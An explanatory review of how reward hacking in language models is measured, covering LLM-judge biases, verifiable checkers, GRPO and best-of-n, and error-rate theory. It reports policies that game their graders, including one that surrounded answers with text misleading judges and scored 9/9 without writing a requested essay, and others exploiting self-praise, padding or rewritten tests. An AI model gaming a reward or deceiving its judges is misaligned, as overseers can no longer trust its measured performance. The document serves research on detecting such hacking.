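# Verifiable task rewards as a check on LLM-judge measurements of reward hacking

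## How reward hacking is measured, and why the measuring instrument matters

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a machine-learning system's score without serving the task that the score is meant to measure. Language models are prone to it because nobody can write a formula for everything that makes an answer good. Developers instead train a model on a stand-in, such as a second model's prediction of what human raters would approve, or a program that compares the final answer with a stored one. Training reinforces whatever scores well on the stand-in, even when it doesn't serve the real aim. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results: padded answers, flattery of the user, invented reasoning and, in models that write code, rewritten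 tests.

To tell whether a model has hacked its reward, a researcher has to distinguish better answers from ones that only score better. Many studies use another language model to do this. That grader can also be wrong, and it may be wrong about exactly the answers that training has made more common. In mathematics, programming and some instruction-following tasks, a short program can grade the output instead.

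### Proxy and gold

The *policy* is the language model that researchers train or sample from. The *proxy reward* is the score that training or selection optimizes. The *gold reward* is a separate score that nobody optimizes and that researchers treat as the truth when judging whether the policy improved. *Overoptimization* occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

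The proxy reward alone cannot reveal this pattern, because it rises whether the answers improve or only please the grader more. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a policy of 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school arithmetic problems, with the verdicts of a 3-billion-parameter model as the reward. Over 150 training steps the share of test answers that the grading model accepted climbed from 57% to 91%. The share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. Anyone who had logged only the first figure would have reported a large improvement. (Wang reserves the word overoptimization for runs in which the gold reward first rises and then falls. The broader sense also covers a gold reward that never rises at all.)

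In the notation of Wang and colleagues, r\*(x, y) is the real value of output y for prompt x, and r̃(x, y) is the proxy. Hacking shifts probability towards outputs with a high r̃ and a low r\*. Nobody observes r\*, so researchers substitute another measurement, the "gold" score, which can also be wrong. If it shares the proxy's errors, both scores rise together and the graph does not show the hacking. Errors that differ from the proxy's may instead make the graph show hacking that never took place.

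### How GRPO and best-of-n put pressure on a proxy

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. In Wang's runs, the policy generated eight solutions to each of eight problems at every step. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that solution.

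If rewards are 1 or 0 and the grader accepts two solutions out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The accepted solutions then get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If the two accepted solutions are fluent but wrong, they still get this advantage, and the policy becomes more likely to write such solutions again. Grading errors cause this harm only when they differ between solutions, because a bonus given equally to all eight cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

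In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n outputs, the proxy scores them, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. A larger n produces more good outputs, but also more that the proxy overrates.

The usual gauge of how far either method has moved the policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

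KL = average of log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], over outputs y drawn from π

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, to hold the policy near its starting point. Wang left that penalty out and logged the divergence only as a gauge. For best-of-n no logging is necessary, because a formula gives the value:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

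Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1)/n, where the first term comes from the factor n and the second from uⁿ⁻¹. Four samples therefore give 0.64 nats, 64 give 3.2, 1,000 give about 6, and 60,000 give about 10.

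The derivation of the KL formula for best-of-n assumes that no two outputs tie, and when they do, the formula can overstate how far the policy moves. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound on the true divergence that depends on each output's initial probability. Graders that return only pass or fail produce ties constantly. If half of a policy's outputs pass and the researcher breaks ties at random, best-of-n can never move the policy by more than log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula already gives 3.2 at n = 64. KL can also mislead in comparisons between methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, so equal KL does not mean equal optimization pressure.

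### Who or what supplies the gold reward

People are the obvious choice of judge, since their approval is often what developers want. But human labels are expensive, and a curve of gold reward against KL takes a great many of them, so Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model (a language model trained to output a single preference score) instead. People also don't always agree. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had graduate-level researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, and the two whose labels they kept agreed on 266.

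The cheapest general substitute is an *LLM judge*, a language model that researchers prompt or train to grade another model's output. A *reference-based judge* compares the answer with a correct answer that researchers supply, while a *reference-free judge* gets only the question and the answer. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a reference-free judge grades how plausible an answer looks rather than whether it is correct, and that a model can learn to exploit this difference during training.

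Wang gives an example in which a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a wrong solution, scoring it 0.82 out of 1. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task is to find the total. The policy correctly calculated 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy and wrote the sum 5 + 8 + 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

A slip of this kind is an error caused by weak reasoning. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish such errors from *biases*, which are systematic shifts in the verdict caused by features unrelated to quality. The distinction matters for reward hacking because a policy can easily learn a style that works on every question, without having to find the particular sums that a judge gets wrong.

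### The main biases of LLM judges

Length bias is among the oldest known biases in LLM judges. Zhou and colleagues rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse answer was longer. The share of previously correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for Auto-J-13B, a model trained specifically for judging. More recently, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict in all 21 judges it audited. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized padded answers. A study that reports "length bias" therefore has to state which judge it used and whether that judge favored longer or shorter answers.

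Position bias arises when a judge compares two answers and their order affects the verdict. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, the rate at which judges chose the first answer differed from one half by 0.002 in the best case and 0.192 in the worst. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order for judges from four older open-weight families, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. Lukassen and colleagues found that, for their 2026 judges, the swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond what repetition alone would change, compared with 21 and 37 for two earlier models. Position bias cannot arise when a judge grades one answer at a time, as in Wang's training runs.

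Many judges also favour a confident tone over a hedged one. When Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer sound certain and the better one less certain, between 6% and 68% of correct verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes the same effect in simulated hiring, where interview answers differed only in hedging. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model praised five of eleven confident answers for exceptional competence or deep understanding, but credited no hedged answer with clear understanding.

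Own-family preference is a judge's extra support for answers from models in its own family. A judge from a strong family will often choose that family's answers because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues held the candidate family fixed and compared the judges. Each of the four families received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Training studies often pair a policy with a judge of the same family, so a gold judge from that family is not neutral.

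Formatting and emotional language also affect LLM judges' verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that style bias could disadvantage models trained on text with little markdown, and Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional tone influences newer judges at least as much as it did those of 2024.

Repeating the measurement does not expose any of this. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the two largest position biases, yet they reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly. A judge's verdicts may also be stable because it misses what changed. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to scientific claims. With the seven judges set to a comparable level of stability, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits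 that should have changed them.

Flaws in an LLM judge can distort the ranking in a one-off comparison of models. The distortion is worse when a policy is optimized against the judge, because the policy can move towards whatever the judge overrates. The distortion then grows with training, to an extent that depends on the judge's error rates.

### What a checker measures

A *checker* is a program that grades an output by a fixed rule, so tone and family resemblance do not affect the grade, and length does only if the rule is about length. When developers use a checker as the training reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the checker is the proxy. A checker can instead supply the gold reward if it is kept out of training. Zhou used exact answers as the gold reward and kept them out of both the judges' inputs and the training reward.

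Answer matching suits questions with one correct result. For the picture problem, the program extracts the final number from the solution and compares it with 41. It rejects 31, however well the solution reads. But it would accept a solution that wrongly gives Peter 9 pictures and Quincy 27, because 5 + 9 + 27 also equals 41.

Unit tests are well suited to checking code. For example, a function that should return the largest number in a list might be tested on the list 3, 1, 2, where the correct answer is 3, and on a list containing only 5, where it is 5. A function that always returns the first item would pass both tests. Held-out tests, which the policy can't see and gets no reward for passing, would catch the error if any of their lists didn't start with its largest number.

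Constraint tests suit instructions about form, such as "use exactly three sentences". A program splits the text at the full stops and counts the sentences. It will pass three sentences on the wrong subject, and it may fail a good summary that mentions a "Dr. Lee" if it takes the abbreviation for the end of a sentence.

Wang and colleagues call verifiable signals narrow because a reward for the final answer ignores the steps that led to it, which leaves room for guesses and invented reasoning. A checker is free of judge bias, but it measures only the property it tests, and that property matches some tasks much more closely than others. The right total is most of what people want from the picture problem, while the sentence count is a small part of what they want from a summary.

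The first question about a finding of reward hacking, or of its absence, is whether checkers confirm the judges' results. When the two disagree, either may be wrong. Wang reviewed 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the answer-matching program had marked wrong, all from runs in which the policy had drifted away from the expected format. The judge was wrong about the large majority, but the program had misread 17, and these were concentrated in runs with the strongest Qwen judge.

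Cases where the judge and the checker agree also need scrutiny, because both can pass the picture solution whose two mistakes cancel out, or the function that returns the first item. We therefore also need to ask what kinds of hacking each checker misses, and answer separately for exact answers, unit tests and constraints.

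## Experiments in which a model serves as the gold reward

The best-known measurements of overoptimization take the gold reward from a second model, usually a larger one, instead of from human raters or a checker. These experiments established that the gold score tends to rise and then fall. Some also show how it can keep rising for the wrong reason.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and defined its scores as correct. They used those scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model had supplied the labels, any disagreement between it and a proxy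 counted as the proxy's error.

Two formulas fitted the gold scores. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α measures how much gold reward the policy gains as it moves, and β how quickly further movement erodes the gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β, and is back at zero at d = α/β. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The peak then lies at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It cannot hold very close to the starting point, as the paper notes, because its slope there is infinite.

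Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt and found that it still predicted the gold score. The formula's constants change smoothly with proxy size, so a researcher can estimate the peak gold score for an untested size. Larger proxies gave higher peaks. Larger policies started from better scores and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL as those of smaller policies. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

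Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing outputs with a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise. For each extra point of proxy reward, the expected gain in gold reward is

Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain is real. This fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise slows the improvement but does not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

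The paper warns that its formulas for these curves may break down for policies that can actively manipulate a proxy, which its own policies were too weak to do. It also warns that the gold score may differ from what people want, since human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match their intent. In one known case, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The experiment leaves out this source of error because it uses no human raters.

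A similar curve appears when there is no separate reward model to exploit. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) applied three such methods to models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that summarize Reddit posts. Their gold reward was a win rate, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

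The win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. When the training objective restrained KL only weakly, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so these results are not evidence for the formula's logarithmic curve over a parabola.

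GPT-4 had not supplied the training labels here, so it was an independent judge with its own biases. DPO tends to lengthen answers, and a bias toward longer answers would have hidden part of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version of the training objective that corrects for length, and the win rate still rose and then fell, so length alone does not explain the pattern.

### A gold score that rises because the judge is fooled

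In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models and found a case in which it gives the wrong answer. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning (distillation), then rewarded them for scores close to the gold ones.

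These judges supplied the reward for GRPO training on open-ended user requests, for up to 1,200 steps. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

When the judges did not reason, most policies followed the familiar pattern, eventually getting the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them while their score from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty with that judge did not prevent it either, at any of the four weights that Liu and colleagues tried.

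With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. In the earlier experiments, this would have counted as success. But when the researchers inspected about 100 of the Llama policy's outputs, they found that it consistently surrounded its answers with text that misled the judge about what the user wanted, what the rules allowed and how good the answer was. One user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits worth changing. The policy wrote no essay, and gpt-oss-120b gave it 9 out of 9. The judge's instructions already warned against answers crafted to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen the warning did not help.

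The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which an LLM judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing part, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's "hard prompts", where o3 scored 86.8%. The policies that started from Qwen models did not score as high on the benchmark, and the first Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts.

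A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training did not predict which outcome followed. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters, multiplied by 100.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | falls |
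| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | falls |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | rises, by deception |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | rises |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to train a model effectively. The results in the table could also arise because a judge that learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b copied its weaknesses, so that whatever fools the judge also fools gpt-oss-120b. Copying cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-4.1 was fooled too and the judges were not distilled from it. And with a distilled reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score did eventually decline.

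The paper reports no exact-answer benchmark results for the trained policies. The 500 hard prompts include mathematics and software problems, but GPT-4.1 grades those too. One published output is a short script meant to save a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. GPT-4.1 rated it significantly better than the baseline's script without running either, whereas a unit test would have run both. The paper therefore doesn't show how much the policies' ability in mathematics or programming changed.

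*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the graders used for training, sums up the result by saying that reasoning judges "moved the hacking to the gold judge". Comparing two graders reveals a hack only if the hack fails on one of them. This hack worked on both, so people had to read the outputs to tell it from an improvement.

### Three gold judges in place of one

A panel of judges should be harder to fool than a single judge if its members make different mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three models from different companies as the gold reward: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They studied rubric rewards, which suit questions in medicine and science that have no single right answer. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one question. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets,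 and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight, so an answer that meets criteria with a combined weight of 7 out of 10 gets 0.7.

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in two of the four main runs, one in medicine and one in science. A strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as the gold reward, supplied it in the other two.

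Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority vote. In medicine, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. In science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The strong judge's error rates were all between 2.4% and 5.5%. These percentages are shares of all criteria. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of unmet criteria that a judge credits, must be higher because its denominator excludes the criteria that the answers met.

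Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the hacking with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous measurement. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, the rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

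The starting values are weaker evidence than the increases. A judge that errs at random will sometimes credit a criterion it did not credit at the previous measurement, even if the answer is no different, and this can count as a new credit. Much of the initial 39% and 63% may be this noise, but noise alone would not make the rates rise by 26 and 12 points during training.

The paper calls its exploitation rates lower bounds because it counts a credit as wrong only when the whole panel rejects it. That is correct if the panel's unanimous rejections are sound. Any mistake that even one panel member shares with the training judge goes uncounted. The panel probably does share some mistakes, because a much better judge still made the same kinds of error, only less often. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the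 same proportions. Both judges credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, read into the answer things it only implied, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the panel's members agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but they do not rule out shared errors.

They also tried a measurement that needs no judge. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then computed how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer as though it could see the rubric. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score was still at or near its highest when training ended. This supports the panel's timing of the peak but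 doesn't test correctness, because a policy can learn to follow a rubric and still make false statements.

The panel's preference also depended on whether it had the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to the rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight is on criteria that reward an answer for including something and only 8.6% is on criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. The policy learned to write long answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

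Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy 0.85 points lower than the original on factual correctness (on a seven-point scale) and 2.91 points lower on conciseness. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges penalize padding, so judge bias may also explain part of the preference for the original policy. These questions have no answer key to separate that bias from a real loss of quality.

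### Adding a known bias to the judge

Another way to study judge errors is to add one on purpose. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a simple model of a judge's score:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the real value of the answer, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is noise. In these terms, hacking raises the average of B but not that of r_true. Since neither quantity is observable, the researchers took the score of an ordinary LLM judge, which they call clean, and added a bonus for a feature of their choice:

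J_biased = J_clean + 0.5·b

The value of b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a fixed layout. The researchers tested each on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, with Qwen3-4B as the policy and J_biased as the reward.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, and the biased score then kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. Learning to exploit it took from 68 training steps for blessings in medical answers to 478 for self-praise in instruction following. The policy exploited a feature sooner if it already tended to occur in good answers early in training, probably because training reinforced it along with those answers. In the other two settings the policy never exploited the bonus, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that it produced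 the feature too rarely to discover the bonus in time.

The advantage of this design is that the size of the hack is known. Subtracting the clean score from the other score leaves 0.5·b, so the average gap is half the share of answers that contain the feature. The clean judge's errors enter both scores equally and cancel, so the gap cannot show whether the policy exploits them too. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore describe the clean score as an operational reference for quality.

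IFBench tests whether answers follow instructions about their form, and programs, not an LLM judge, check the answers. The policy trained on the instruction-following tasks with the clean score got 33.3% on IFBench. The policies that had learned to exploit particular words or a fixed layout got 27.3%, and the one that had learned self-praise got 23.7%. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, above the 8.5 of the policy trained on the clean score.

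Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge happens to give higher scores for some of the same features that the biased reward encouraged. But the two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so a policy could get worse at following formal constraints while answering general questions about as well as before.

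## Theory: what error rates imply about measured hacking

Two error rates determine how far a judge's score departs from the truth. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that a grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a policy's accuracy is a, then

acceptance = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

The *judge–truth gap* is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are right. Subtracting a from both sides gives the form that Zhou uses:

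gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR)

The gap is the number of wrong answers the judge accepts minus the number of right answers it rejects, as a share of all answers. It cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong.

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. The judge has a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.65, close to what Zhou measured for a 4-billion-parameter model judging its own answers before training. It accepts 192 of the right answers and 520 of the wrong ones, so measured accuracy is 71% when true accuracy is 20%. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, and the FPR rises to 0.90 while true accuracy stays the same. The judge now accepts 192 + 720 = 912 answers, so measured accuracy rises by 20 percentage points to 91%, entirely because the judge accepts 200 more wrong answers.

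With a policy that is right 90% of the time, the original judge would accept 929 answers, a gap of 3 points. Even if it accepted every wrong answer, the gap would be 6 points. The gap can therefore be largest when the policy is weak or the task is hard for it, because the judge then has more wrong answers to accept. Before any training, Zhou found a gap of 9 points on difficult competition mathematics, where the policy could reason at length and got 64% right. On grade-school problems, with its reasoning suppressed, the same model got 21% right and the gap was 51 points.

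The bound that Zhou calls falsifiable can fail only if it is calculated from the policy's accuracy before training. With the current accuracy it always holds, because acceptance cannot exceed 100%. The version that uses the starting accuracy is guaranteed only while training does not make the policy less accurate. In Wang's run with grade-school problems, accuracy fell, and the final gap of 66 points was just within the 67 that the starting accuracy allows.

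A judge can make many errors and still show a small gap, because false positives and false negatives offset each other. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that matched recommended items to a catalogue made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these errors moved the overall rate by only 4 points.

### Correcting a judge's score

If a researcher knows both error rates, the formula for acceptance can be solved for accuracy:

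a = (acceptance − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with a confidence interval. The correction works only for a judge that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

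*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. It measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes, as the paper states, that the error rates are the same across the whole set. That may be reasonable for a fixed collection of reviews, but it fails for a policy in training, whose outputs change in whatever direction the judge rewards.

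In the worked example, the correction gives the right result at the start: (0.712 − 0.65) / (0.96 − 0.65) = 0.20. After training, the same error rates give (0.912 − 0.65) / 0.31, or about 85%, while the true accuracy is still 20%. The estimate is too high by

(1 − a) × (new FPR − old FPR) / (TPR − old FPR)

The correction divides by 0.31, so it turns a spurious 20-point rise in acceptance into a spurious 65-point rise in accuracy. A researcher who calibrated the judge once, before training, would overestimate the improvement by more than one who never corrected the score.

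Error rates can also shift when nobody optimizes against the judge. *Checking the Checkers* cites a reference-free judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Its FPR was therefore 0.32 for the weak models and 0.83 for the stronger ones.

Calibrating again after training gives the correct accuracy in principle, since (0.912 − 0.90) / 0.06 = 0.20. But it requires correct labels for the trained policy's answers, and with those the researcher could estimate accuracy directly. The corrected accuracy is also sensitive to small errors in the new FPR. If the researcher estimates it as 0.89 instead of 0.90, the corrected accuracy is 31%, and with 0.91 it is 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites the general rule that the variance of the estimate grows with 1 / (TPR − FPR)². Here TPR − FPR falls from 0.31 to 0.06,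 which multiplies the variance by about 27.

Such failures occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports corrected rates below zero for three of four results on a film catalogue, where the FPR was estimated from three labelled items. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can only rescale the judge's positive verdicts, so it could not recover any of these defects.

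### Why a second judge or a panel may not help

If reference-free judges all grade plausibility, as Zhou argues, the members of a panel will tend to make the same mistakes. Call an answer's plausibility s, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts a wrong answer with plausibility s. The argument assumes that every qᵢ rises with s, or at least never falls, and that once s is fixed the judges decide independently. A panel that accepts an answer only if all its members do then has

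FPR of the panel = average of q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × …

For example, suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then has an FPR of 50%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. Because they tend to accept the same wrong answers, all three accept 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, this rises to 73%. Majority voting does not solve this problem, and neither does any other rule under which an extra vote in favour never turns acceptance into rejection.

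Zhou tested this with judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would have accepted 24% of the untrained policy's wrong answers, the product of the three FPRs, but it accepted 44%. After training, independent errors would have produced a rate of 47%, and the panel accepted 55%. Overlap between the judges' errors therefore explains much of the panel's weakness at the start but rather little of it at the end, when two of the judges accepted more than 90% of wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar lack of independence among stronger models, with nine frontier judges providing about two effective votes.

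Assuming that judges err independently at a given s usually overstates how well the panel performs, since any further tendency to err together makes it worse. Judges that specialized in different kinds of mistake could do better than the model predicts. The more doubtful assumption is that all judges respond to one shared quality in the same direction. Padding, for example, raises some judges' scores and lowers others'. A judge that ran the code or redid the arithmetic should be no more likely to accept a wrong answer because it looked better. Including one such judge is enough to limit the panel's errors if acceptance must be unanimous, because the panel then never accepts more wrong answers than its strictest member, although it may reject more right ones.

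### A judge that commits to its own answer first

Zhou describes a judge that has this property. It works out its own answer without using the policy's, and accepts only if the two match exactly. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

FPR ≤ 1 − solving accuracy

where the solving accuracy covers only the questions that the policy got wrong. With a solving accuracy of 93%, the FPR can be at most 7%. The FPR Zhou measured was 1.2%, which is lower because the judge and the policy can both be wrong and still disagree. When the same judge merely had instructions to recompute the answer before scoring the policy's, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That is ten times the limit for an independent solver, so the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's.

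Restricting the calculation to questions that the policy got wrong matters when both models find the same questions hard. Suppose the judge solves 930 of 1,000 questions, the policy gets 100 wrong, and all 70 of the judge's failures are among those 100. The judge then solves only 30% of the questions that the policy got wrong, and its FPR on them could be as high as 70%. Zhou lists strongly correlated errors as a limitation. The method also needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer that a program can match.

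An answer key is the limiting case, a solver that is always right. Checking against it gives an FPR of zero if the key is correct and the program reads and compares the answers properly. Real checkers don't always meet those conditions, and a policy trained on a checker's reward can exploit the checker's errors too.

### Random and exploitable errors in checkers

A single number, Youden's index, summarizes how well any grader separates right answers from wrong ones:

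J = 1 − FPR − FNR = TPR − FPR

FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the grader rejects. J is the denominator in the Rogan–Gladen correction. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what J implies for training with GRPO. A right answer earns an average reward equal to the TPR, and a wrong answer one equal to the FPR. The difference is J. Dividing by the standard deviation σ, as GRPO does, gives right answers an average advantage of J/σ over wrong ones. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η the learning rate, then

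dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

When J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the grader's errors affect only how long that takes. When J is zero, the policy drifts, and when J is negative, wrong answers eventually replace correct ones. Rad and colleagues randomly corrupted the rewards in experiments on writing Python programs and found the predicted boundary at J = 0.

Eventual success is of limited use when the training budget is fixed. For J = 0.3, *Checking the Checkers* reports final scores from these experiments of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The equation also assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. In Zhou's experiments, accuracy did not improve even though J was still positive after training, at 0.06. Zhou did not use GRPO, but the assumption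 would have failed with GRPO too, because the policy had moved towards the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) bases its classification of errors on this assumption. An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or output, such as a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* calls a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

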